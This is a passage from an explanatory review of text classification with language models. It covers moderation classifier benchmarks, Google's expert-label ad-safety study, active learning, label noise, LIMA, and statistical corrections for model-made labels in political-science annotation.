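| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 78.6% | 66.1% | 39.5% | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 35.4% | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 74.7% | 64.7% | 62.3% | 31.0% | 3.2 |

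The two "caught" columns show how many harmful texts each model caught while flagging at most 5% of safe ones. A team meets such a limit by raising the score at which the system flags a text. This works poorly for the prompted reasoning models because they give nearly all their answers a probability close to 0 or 1. A threshold strict enough to remove false alarms therefore removes many correct flags too. On requests, DeepSeek's F1 score almost matched Iris's, but DeepSeek caught far fewer harmful requests under the 5% limit.

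Ovalle and colleagues built both the Iris classifier and its test, which may favour Iris. They took four public sets of requests and removed texts whose original labels appeared to conflict with their policy. On the remaining texts, Iris averaged an F1 of 94.1% and DeepSeek 94.0%, while the two gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 86.2% and 88.6%. DeepSeek had helped choose which texts to remove, so its score may be too high. Still, Iris's advantage over gpt-oss-safeguard is better supported than its advantage over the best general models.

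Most of the labels used to train Iris came from prompting a group of language models to apply the written policy to the 60,361 records. Their labels matched the majority label from three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Prompting reduced the need for human labellers, but the classifier still learned from a large labelled dataset.

The study also included OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, on which gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had scored 82.9% with OpenAI's policies. With Reflection's policy, it scored 61.9% on the original labels. Those labels reflect OpenAI's rules, so a model that correctly follows Reflection's policy will appear to make mistakes where the two differ. Differences in prompts and settings may also have contributed to the lower score.

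Training on many labels does not guarantee good results on another platform. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's full policy to Shieldstral, which was trained on 54.1 million samples. It flagged 34% of the random posts, although fewer than 3% were harmful, and its F1 was 0.13. The general Mistral model they compared it with scored 0.35. This supports the claim that the applicability of training data matters more than its quantity, since much of the work on Shieldstral went into judging conversations with AI systems, not social media posts.

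OpenAI uses both methods. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small trained classifiers pick out content that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner then applies the detailed policy to it. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts the rules as it learns more about the risks. Safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some launches.

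## Ad safety: a few hundred expert labels against 100,000 crowd labels

A trained classifier can beat a prompted model at moderation, but it needs labels. Google has said that its older ad-safety models often relied on hundreds of thousands or millions of violating examples. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Google employees Krause and Chang (2025) reported that a small model fine-tuned on a few hundred expert labels agreed with experts more closely than the same model fine-tuned on about 100,000 crowd labels. The result fits the claim that label quality matters more than quantity, but the experiment also changed which ads people labelled and how common violations were in the training set. The result is not evidence that prompting alone is enough, because the method trains the model.

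### Finding the ads that experts should label

Krause and Chang use clickbait as their example. Fewer than 1% of the ads in Google's traffic are clickbait, so an expert who labelled 400 random ads would expect to find fewer than four cases. Their method finds more useful ads in six steps:

1. A general model receives a description of clickbait, sometimes with a few examples, and labels a very large pool of ads as clickbait or benign. It misses many true cases at this stage.
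2. A program groups the ads labelled clickbait into clusters of similar ads, then does the same for the ads labelled benign.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the program picks out pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels.
4. Experts label both ads in each pair. If there are too many pairs for the budget, those that represent a larger part of the pool come first.
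5. The team splits the expert labels at random into a test set and a training set, and fine-tunes the model on the training set.
6. The process repeats with the tuned model until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until agreement stops rising.

Suppose the first model labels "This 5-minute trick ERASES back pain" as clickbait and "Erase back pain in 5 minutes" as benign (both ads are invented). An expert's decision on this pair shows where the policy separates clickbait from benign ads. A label on an ad for garden chairs would improve the model very little, because it already classifies such ads correctly.

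However, the method has the same blind spot as using a prompt to find rare clinical notes. If the first model labels a whole style of clickbait as benign, and labels nothing similar as clickbait, no pair will include that style, so it will reach neither the experts nor the test set.

### Gains for the larger model only

Krause and Chang fine-tuned two versions of Gemini Nano on two ad-safety tasks, one simpler and one harder. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between the model and the experts.

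| Task | Model size | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on expert labels | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Simpler | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model's kappa rose by 56% on the simpler task and 65% on the harder one, though these increases look large partly because the starting scores were low. The expert labels closed 44% of the gap between the model and the experts on the simpler task and 27% on the harder one. If the model and the experts each flagged about 40% of the test ads, the rise in kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 on the simpler task means that they went from agreeing on about 69% of the ads to about 79%. By the same calculation, two experts agreed on about 91%.

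The smaller model did no better with expert labels than with crowd labels. It needed far fewer expert labels to reach the same kappa of 0.13, but that score is too low to be useful. The model may have been too small to learn the distinction from either set.

The test sets were small, with about 250 ads for the simpler task and 150 for the harder one. A rough calculation gives each kappa a margin of error of about 0.11 on the simpler task and 0.15 on the harder one. The gain of 0.20 is therefore fairly convincing, but the gain of 0.15, on its own, could be due to chance.

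### A reduction of 200 to 400 times

The experiment reduced the training data by a factor of about 220 for the simpler task and 400 for the harder one, not 10,000. Krause and Chang give about 450 expert-labelled training ads for the simpler task (400 in another passage) and 250 for the harder one, compared with 100,000 crowd labels. They describe the reduction as three orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 1,000.

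The 10,000-fold figure refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang report reductions of "up to four orders of magnitude". They give no label counts or scores for those models. At that ratio, a system that now needs 450 labels would previously have needed 4.5 million. That is plausible given what Google has said about its older models, but outsiders can't check it.

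The size of the reduction also depends on what one counts. Including the test ads, the experts labelled about 650 ads for the simpler task and 400 for the harder one, about 150 to 250 times fewer than the crowd. At least two experts rated each ad, so the reduction in individual judgements was smaller still. The crowd sets contained about 5,000 violations each and the expert training sets roughly 100 to 180, so the reduction in labelled violations was about 30 to 50 times.

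### Several changes at once

| | Crowd labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | Crowd workers | Pairs of experts |
| Choice of ads | Not described | Similar pairs with different labels |
| Share of violations | About 5% | About 40% |
| Training labels | About 100,000 | 250 to 450 |

Any of the first three differences could have produced the gain. Three experiments that Krause and Chang do not report would help separate them. Crowd workers could label the same few hundred borderline ads, which would show what the experts added. Experts could label a few hundred ordinary ads, which would show what the selection added. The team could also keep all 5,000 violations in a crowd set and discard benign ads until 12,500 ads remained, 40% of them violations.

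The paper reports that the crowd workers' labels were worse than the experts', with a kappa against the experts of 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the harder one. But those kappas come from borderline ads, which the method had picked because they were confusing. The crowd flagged only about 5% of the ads in its own dataset, so it wrongly flagged at most about 5% of them, and its labels on ordinary ads were probably much better than its labels on the borderline ones.

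The test set also consisted of borderline ads, which favours a model trained on similar ads. Fewer than 1% of ads in real traffic are clickbait, so a model trained on a set that is 40% clickbait might flag too many ads. The experiment doesn't show which model would do better on real traffic.

Krause and Chang found that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts agreed with each other at a kappa above 0.8. This suggests that label quality matters, although the larger model also improved on the harder task, where the experts' kappa was only 0.78.

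The experiment used the prompted model to find ads for the experts. Krause and Chang report no test-set score for a prompted model, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning was necessary.

### Does choosing the texts help?

Google's method is a form of active learning, in which a model picks the texts it would learn most from and people label only those. The idea is much older than large language models, and its savings are hard to predict. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of language-technology researchers and practitioners, found that uncertain savings were still one of the main obstacles to its adoption, as in a similar survey more than 15 years earlier.

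In *LLM on a Budget* (2025), Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve trained small classifiers on labels from a large language model. When they favoured texts the small classifier was uncertain about, they needed up to 80% fewer labels than when they chose texts at random. That is at most a fivefold reduction, far smaller than Google's.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested selection in a different setting, training models on which of two answers people prefer, and found little or no benefit over choosing examples at random. One of its explanations, which may also apply to classification, is that modern models have already learned so much that selection has less to add.

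Most tests of active learning assume that every label is correct. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead paid nine or ten people to label 3,000 texts from each of three datasets. Starting from 500 correct labels, they then compared eight ways of spending a fixed budget, with more accurate labellers costing more.

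No method was consistently best, and a small, accurate batch of labels beat a larger, less accurate one on only one of the two datasets. On film plots, where the labellers averaged only 56% accuracy, the best method asked several people about each text and added about four texts per round, three of them correctly labelled. The worst method added about 28, of which only 13 were correctly labelled. On consumer complaints, where the labellers averaged 79%, a method that added 19 texts per round, 8 of them correctly labelled, beat the one that added four with three correct.

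### Why more labels fix some errors and not others

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) calls a labelling error random if the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other categories, and systematic if the mislabelled texts in one category all receive the same wrong label. For example, a tired worker who presses the wrong key makes random errors, while one who believes that medical ads can't be clickbait makes systematic errors.

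Suppose $n$ similar ads are all clickbait, and workers independently mislabel each one as benign with probability $e$. On average, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by $n(1-2e)$, and this lead typically varies by about $2\sqrt{ne(1-e)}$. With an error rate of 30% and 10 ads, the lead is 4, give or take 3, so wrong labels could still outnumber correct ones. With 1,000 ads, it is 400, give or take 29. The lead grows in proportion to $n$, but the variation grows only in proportion to its square root, so with enough ads, a model that learns the most common label will almost certainly learn the right one.

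If the error rate for a type of ad is above 50%, the wrong labels have the lead, and collecting more of them makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. This can happen even when the average error rate is low. Suppose a pool contains ten equally common types of ad and 10% of its labels are wrong:

| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Where the errors are | 10% of every type | Every ad of one type |
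| What a model learns from many labels | The right answer for all ten types | The right answer for nine types |
| Accuracy on correct test labels | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy on test labels from the same workers | 90% | 100% |

The last row shows that a test set labelled by the same workers makes the worse model look perfect. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns about this problem, and *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) observed it with realistic human errors: as the share of these errors rose, measured performance improved while true performance fell. Human mistakes tend to depend on the text, so a model can learn them as if they were part of the task.

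The crowd labels that Totakura and colleagues collected show clear signs of systematic error. On AG News, a dataset with four news topics, all ten workers mislabelled 89 of the 3,000 texts. The workers averaged 74% accuracy, so if their errors had been independent, we would expect far fewer than one such text. One of the 89 reported that currency traders expected the dollar to fall. Nine workers labelled it business and one labelled it sport, but the dataset labels it world news. Business seems at least as sensible, so the disagreement may reflect the dataset's conventions. As with the disagreements between legal coders, a clearer definition would probably help more than extra labels.

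### What a noisy label is worth

When errors are random, extra labels can make up for them. In theory, some classifiers can still reach the right answers with nearly half of their labels wrong at random, as *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves for unlimited data. For two categories, a rough rule is that random errors at rate $e$ multiply the number of labels needed by

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

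because each label's average contribution shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of that factor. An error rate of 20% would require 2.8 times as many labels, and 40% would require 25 times as many.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured this with Laya, one of the models from the moderation tests. They fine-tuned it on support messages and similar short texts that a language model had written and labelled, with some of the labels changed to wrong ones. They tested random errors, which could be any wrong category, and "confusable" errors, which always used the category that well-trained models most often mistook for the right one.

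| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 281 | None added | 74.6% |
| 564 | None added | 79.8% |
| 987 | None added | 82.7% |
| 2,818 | None added | 86.9% |
| 2,818 | 10%, random | 86.7% |
| 2,818 | 20%, random | 83.5% |
| 2,818 | 40%, random | 78.1% |
| 2,818 | 20%, confusable | 79.4% |

The larger set often performed better despite its errors. With 20% of its labels wrong at random, it slightly outperformed a clean set about a third of its size, and with 40% wrong it outperformed one a tenth of its size. Khan and Misri estimate that the 2,818 labels with 20% random errors were as useful as about 1,098 clean ones, a ratio of 2.6. The rule predicts a similar ratio of 2.8, though most of their tasks have more than two categories.

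Confusable errors did much more harm than random ones. At the same 20% rate, the 2,818 labels were worth only about 455 clean ones, a ratio of 6. With 12 topics, random errors are spread over 11 wrong answers, while confusable errors for a given topic all give the same wrong answer. Correct labels still outnumber wrong ones 80 to 20, so more labels should eventually help. The same shouldn't be expected when errors affect every text of one type.

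At either ratio, cheap labels are the better buy if careful labels cost ten times as much, but careful labels are the better buy if they cost only twice as much. The figures are approximate, because Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition once and used no human labels.

Some models lose more accuracy when many labels are wrong. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, reversed some of the labels on positive and negative reviews. Reversing 20% lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points in three models. Reversing 40% lowered it by 9 points in Llama-2 and 16 in GPT-2, while Qwen2's accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, not far above guessing. Llama-2 was slightly more accurate with 30% of the labels reversed than with none, so individual results in this study are unreliable.

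On Google's harder task, a kappa of 0.41 means that the crowd disagreed with the experts on very roughly 28% of the borderline ads. Even if that share of all 100,000 crowd labels had been wrong at random, by the same rule they would be as useful as about 19,000 correct labels, many times more than the 250 from experts. Random mistakes therefore can't explain why the expert set produced better results. Either the crowd consistently misread certain kinds of ad, or much of the improvement came from the choice of ads and the higher share of violations.

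### A thousand good examples

The best-known case for quality over quantity comes from training chatbots. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters into a capable assistant using only a thousand examples. They took 750 questions and answers from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the other 250 themselves. People judged the assistant's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and tended to prefer them to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

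Zhou and colleagues then varied the fine-tuning data for a smaller model and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by about half a point, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not raise it further. They concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering.

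Later work questioned what "quality" meant here. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, used the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets and got better results than with LIMA's carefully selected ones. Language models judged the answers, and they may favour length. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, argue that people often use the term without defining it. Among the simple measures they tested, the share of each example taken up by the answer was the best predictor of useful training data.

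Careful selection can still help when much of a dataset is redundant. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10% of the examples outperformed models trained on all of them in nearly every test. But *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) cites earlier work in which common selection methods did worse than random choice after counting the computation used for selection.

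LIMA's result applies less well to tasks with right and wrong answers, which include classification. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that about 100 examples were enough to teach a model the format of an answer, but that accuracy in mathematics and multi-step questions kept rising with thousands more. They also fine-tuned one model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself:

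| Task | LIMA's examples | Examples of the task |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% |

GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to the mathematics problems 84% of the time, even though most of them were wrong. A wrong answer in a good style can therefore rank above a correct one on preference scores like those behind LIMA's reputation.

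The gap in accuracy with the same number of examples is evidence that the labels' applicability matters, as was the transfer test between courts. But there can also be too few applicable labels. For example, sorting the Chilean referrals by medical specialty kept improving with more labels.

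## Political and social texts: prompted models as annotators

Political scientists label texts to answer questions about groups, such as whether one party attacks the courts more often than another. They can tolerate mistakes on single texts as long as the totals are right. Many now have a prompted model label the whole dataset. The newest models agree with human coders about as often as the coders agree with each other, but the models' errors can still produce a false finding. Correcting for these errors statistically requires a random sample of texts labelled by experts, usually a few hundred.

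### ChatGPT against crowd workers

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave GPT-3.5 the codebook they had written for their research assistants, with no demonstrations. They used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly from collections about content moderation. The tasks were to decide:

- whether a text was relevant
- which of six topics it covered
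- whether it favoured repealing Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts
- whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution
- which of 14 policy angles it took

Crowd workers with good approval records did the same tasks from the same instructions. On average, ChatGPT's labels matched the research assistants' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers' labels did, and they cost about a thirtieth as much.

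ChatGPT's accuracy was still modest. It ranged from 59% to 83% on relevance, which had only two categories, and Gilardi and colleagues measured it only on texts where both assistants had agreed. Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 79% for two assistants and 56% for two crowd workers. ChatGPT was therefore consistent, but two runs of one model can repeat the same mistake.

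The 59% figure was for tweets from January 2023, where ChatGPT often misjudged posts about the suspension of particular users. Gilardi and colleagues attributed this to the lack of examples in the prompt, so adding one or two might have helped.

### Tuned models against faulty prompts

A year later, Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, found that fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. They trained five small models on each of four tasks, kept 200 texts per task for testing, and prompted larger models with an instruction but no examples. The scores are macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

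| Task | Training labels | Best tuned model | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Always the most common category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is news about the US economy positive or negative? | About 1,170 | 90 | 84 | 83 | 42 |
| Does a tweet support Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court? | About 1,170 | 93 | 51 | 57 | 33 |
| Does a German political text express anger? | About 7,770 | 85 | 18 | 14 | 42 |
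| How strongly does a nationalist party oppose the EU? (three levels) | About 3,150 | 82 | 26 | 25 | 30 |

The tuned models did not need all these labels. When Bucher and Martini trained a large version of RoBERTa on smaller sets, its scores rose quickly until the sets reached 200 to 500 labels, then began to level off.

Only the first row looks like a fair comparison. The prompt for the second task didn't mention Kavanaugh. Its options were a negative or a positive "attitudinal stance towards", with nothing after "towards". A tweet that attacks senators for opposing Kavanaugh is hostile in tone but supports him, and the prompt didn't specify whether to label the tone or the support. The tuned models could learn this from their training labels.

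The EU prompt had a similar fault. Human coders had put calls for reform and criticism of EU policies in the middle category, which held 83% of the texts. The prompt named that category "Pro-Leave demands", which poorly describes calls for reform.

On the two-category anger task, the prompted models classified only 15% to 20% of the texts correctly, while guessing would give about 50%. Reversing every answer would have raised GPT-3.5 from 15% to 85%, close to the best fine-tuned model's 89%. A mix-up of the two labels during scoring seems likely. Malformed answers can't be the cause, because Bucher and Martini repeated each request until the model returned a valid label. The study is therefore evidence that fine-tuning leads by 6 points on economic news, but it provides little evidence about the other three tasks.

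### Newer models and human disagreement

In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) prompted nine current models on 34 political tasks, using the original coding instructions where possible. On the Kavanaugh tweets, GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 0.95, about the same as Bucher and Martini's best tuned model, though the two studies calculated F1 differently.

Most tasks were harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average F1, at 0.67, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.66. Gemma 4 31B, which Hilbig ran on a laptop, averaged 0.65. Even on the material from Gilardi and colleagues, the best score for stance was only 0.57, compared with 0.95 for relevance. Commercial models averaged 0.70 on simple tasks but 0.57 on those with many categories or several labels per text.

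GPT-5.5 led on 13 tasks and Claude on eight, so Hilbig recommends comparing several models on 100 to 300 hand-labelled texts before choosing one. RoBERTa made most of its gains on Bucher and Martini's tasks with about as many labels. Hilbig did not test any tuned models, so the benchmark does not show whether those labels would be better used to choose a prompted model or to tune a model like RoBERTa.

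Some of the low scores may be due to the human labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and labelled them independently. They gave the same written codebooks to 13 models and 165 crowd workers. All the models except one older, weaker one agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less.

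The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the researchers. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement for both people and models. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest running several models and having a person review the texts on which the models disagree, since the reviewer may find a gap in the codebook.

The human standard in this study was not especially high. The three researchers applied other people's concepts, and they avoided discussing difficult cases so they would have no more information than the models. The law students in Thalken and colleagues' study of judicial reasoning needed weeks of practice to become consistent. Coders with that much training might agree with each other more than with any model.

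### How accurate labels can produce a false finding

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 press releases from each of two parties, and 20% of each party's releases attack the courts. The model labels the first party's releases perfectly, but it wrongly labels another 10% of the second party's releases as attacks because that party writes more bluntly. The model is right on 95% of the texts overall, but its labels put the rate of attacks at 20% for the first party and 30% for the second. That gap is about five times its standard error, so it would be statistically significant. Labelling more press releases this way would make the false finding look even more certain.

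Errors that affect both parties equally shrink a real difference between them but don't create a false one. If the true shares were 20% and 30%, and the model got a random 10% of each party's labels wrong, the measured shares would be 26% and 34%. The difference would shrink from 10 points to 8, making it harder to detect.

Errors can also vary by period or source. ChatGPT's accuracy in judging relevance was 70% for moderation tweets from 2020 and 2021 and 59% for those from January 2023. A researcher who used its labels to track the debate could mistake its errors on suspensions for a change in what people were discussing. Its accuracy was 81% on news articles about moderation, so a comparison of newspapers with Twitter would have the same problem.

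In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### When the choice of model changes the result

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. They collected 37 labelling tasks and 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with labels from 18 models, each run with five to seven prompts.

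GPT-4o had the lowest error rate. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, its labels showed one 26% of the time. Where the human labels showed a difference, its labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. With the two situations weighted equally, its labels led to the wrong conclusion in 31% of cases. Labels from the smallest models did so in about 50% of cases, hardly better than random labels at 53%.

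A high score on the labelling task did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one case, using the tweets by members of Congress from Gilardi and colleagues' study, Baumann and colleagues found that 16% of the conclusions were wrong despite an F1 of 96%. On another task, half the conclusions were wrong despite an F1 of 93%.

The term "LLM hacking" comes from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. A dishonest researcher could do the same with prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Researchers can guard against this by registering their models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

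The 31% is not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong, because about half the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword, and errors were most common when the human result was close to the threshold for significance. A second team of human coders would also overturn some of those borderline results. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a limit of 20 tokens per answer prevented them from reasoning before they answered. Newer models probably do better, but an average F1 of 0.67 on Hilbig's tasks still allows many errors that favour one group.

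### Correcting the total with expert labels

A researcher can estimate the model's bias and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that needs model labels for a large set of $N$ texts, and both model and expert labels for a small random sample of $n$. If $f$ is the model's label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and $Y$ the expert's, the corrected share is

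$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_j)-Y_j\bigr)$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ are the texts in the large set and $x_j$ those in the sample. The first term is the model's total, and the second is the amount by which the model overstates it.

Suppose the model marks 20% of 10,000 speeches as attacks on the courts. In a random sample of 500, the model flags 100 speeches and experts flag 80. The model overstates the share by 20 out of 500, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 16%.

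The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{s^2_f}{N}}$$

where $s^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the model's errors and $s^2_f$ the variance of its labels. The margin depends on how often the model and the experts disagree, and the 4-point gap alone doesn't reveal that. Say the model wrongly flagged 30 speeches and missed 10. Its error is then +1 for 30 speeches, −1 for 10 and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 40/500 − 0.04², or 0.0784. The variance of its labels is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.0784/500 + 0.16/10,000), or 2.6 points, so the true share is probably between 13.4% and 18.6%. (The formula assumes that the 500 are separate from the 10,000, but this makes little difference here.)

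Without the correction, the researcher would have reported 20% with a margin of 0.8 points, which looks more precise but is probably wrong.

Other patterns of error can produce the same 4-point gap:

| Wrongly flagged, of 500 | Missed, of 500 | Corrected estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 16% | 1.9 points |
| 30 | 10 | 16% | 2.6 points |
| 70 | 50 | 16% | 4.4 points |
| Expert labels only | Expert labels only | 16% | 3.2 points |

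In the second row, the model's labels help about as much as another 280 expert labels would. In the third, the model is so unreliable that the researcher would do better to ignore it. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the model's labels a weight $\lambda$, which changes the estimate to

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j-\lambda f(x_j)\bigr)$$

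Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original correction, and setting $\lambda = 0$ uses the expert labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a suitable weight guarantees an estimate at least as precise as expert labels alone would give. In the example, a weight of about 0.64 would reduce the margin in the second row from 2.6 to 2.2 points. In the third row, the best weight is about 0.17, and the margin is almost the same as with expert labels alone.

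### Comparing groups after the correction

Researchers usually want to compare groups, not just estimate one share. For this, Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning, which replaces each text's label with

$$\tilde{Y} = g + \frac{R}{\pi}(Y-g)$$

Here $g$ is the predicted label, $R$ is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability that the text was chosen for an expert. If experts label 500 of 10,000 speeches, $\pi$ is 0.05. In the simplest version, $g$ is the prompted model's label, and a speech that no expert has read keeps that label. If the model flagged a speech and the expert disagreed, the new value is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1), or −19, because each speech in the sample represents 20 in the collection. Such values make no sense for a single speech, but they average 16% over the whole collection. The researcher can then regress them on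 party or year. If the model overstates attacks by only one party, the researcher will see this in the expert sample.

The method works only if every text has a known, nonzero chance of being labelled by an expert and the expert labels are accurate. If experts label only the easy texts, or only this year's, their labels can't correct errors in the rest.

Reusing labels can also make intervals too narrow. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found this in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* when the same data were used for both training and correction. Choosing a prompt by its score on the expert sample would probably have a similar effect, so researchers need separate labels for this step. Egami and colleagues train $g$ on the expert labels, but they split the texts into groups so that no label is used to correct a prediction from a model trained on it.

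In Egami and colleagues' tests, a prompted model classified a set of texts about misinformation with 78% accuracy. When its labels were used without correction, 95% intervals for the share of misinformation contained the true value in fewer than 1% of trials. With 100 expert labels and the correction, the intervals contained the true value in 96% of trials. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone, about the same improvement as adding 35 expert labels. On a toxicity task, where the model was right only 57% of the time, its labels added almost nothing to the expert labels.

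Few-shot prompting can make the correction more useful. In a regression on bills in Congress, adding zero-shot GPT-3 labels reduced the typical error by 14% compared with using expert labels alone. Adding GPT-3 labels from a prompt with five examples reduced it by 31%, about as much as doubling the number of expert labels would.

Baumann and colleagues were less positive about such corrections, which greatly reduced false findings, in one case to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but missed many more real differences. The share of real differences missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than when human and model labels were simply mixed, largely because there were so few human labels. If the 500 expert labels in the speech example were split equally between two parties, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, and a real difference of 3 points would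 usually go undetected.

With 1,000 human labels and no model, Baumann and colleagues reached the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that used model labels. This is surprising, because combining model and human labels with a well-chosen weight should never do worse than using the human labels alone. One possible reason is that the method has to estimate the weight from the same limited set of human labels.

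### Training a small model on a large model's labels

Model-made labels can also serve as training data, as they did for Reflection's moderation classifier. In the Federal Reserve's test of active learning, Luccioli and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open model, to label two collections of texts. Gemma sorted public comments on the Fed's announcements and regulations by type of commenter, such as banks, government or the general public, and news headlines by whether they implied rising, falling or flat GDP. The team then trained five kinds of small classifier to reproduce Gemma's labels, aiming to process large collections efficiently. The fastest ran 35 times as fast as DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT.

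To reduce the number of labels Gemma had to produce, a program drew texts at random and checked how confident the small classifier was about each. It then sent a text to Gemma with probability

$$1-\max_k p(k \mid x)$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the small classifier's probability for category $k$. If the classifier gave a comment 40% for government, 35% for the general public and 25% for banks, the comment had a 60% chance of going to Gemma. If it was 95% sure of one category, the chance was 5%. The random element keeps the program from choosing only texts from one confusing part of the collection, and it avoids having to score every text after each round of training.

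The table shows how many of Gemma's labels each classifier needed on the public comments. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across the categories.

| Small classifier | Target | Selected texts | Random texts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 90% accuracy | 875 | 2,075 | 58% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 90% accuracy | 2,250 | More than 6,275 | At least 64% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 90% accuracy | 1,825 | More than 6,275 | At least 71% |
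| Random forest | 80% balanced accuracy | 1,200 | More than 6,275 | At least 81% |

The reported saving of up to 80% matches the last row. The same random forest gained little or nothing from the selection when measured by ordinary accuracy. DistilBERT, the classifier most like the tuned models in other studies, typically needed only 10% to 20% fewer labels, and that figure comes from a single run.

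The saving is in the number of comments Gemma has to label, not the number people have to label. Luccioli and colleagues treated Gemma's labels as correct when they tested the small classifiers, so 90% accuracy means 90% agreement with Gemma. If Gemma were right about 85% of the comments, a classifier that agreed with it 90% of the time could be right about anywhere from 75% to 95%. Like a test against crowd labels, this test can't detect systematic errors in the labels themselves.

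The correction with expert labels would work here too, because it doesn't depend on where the predictions come from. The Fed could have experts label a few hundred randomly chosen comments and use those labels to correct the small classifier's totals. The classifier would not have been trained on the expert labels, since it was trained only on Gemma's.

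## Intent, sentiment and hate speech: classifiers that need no labels

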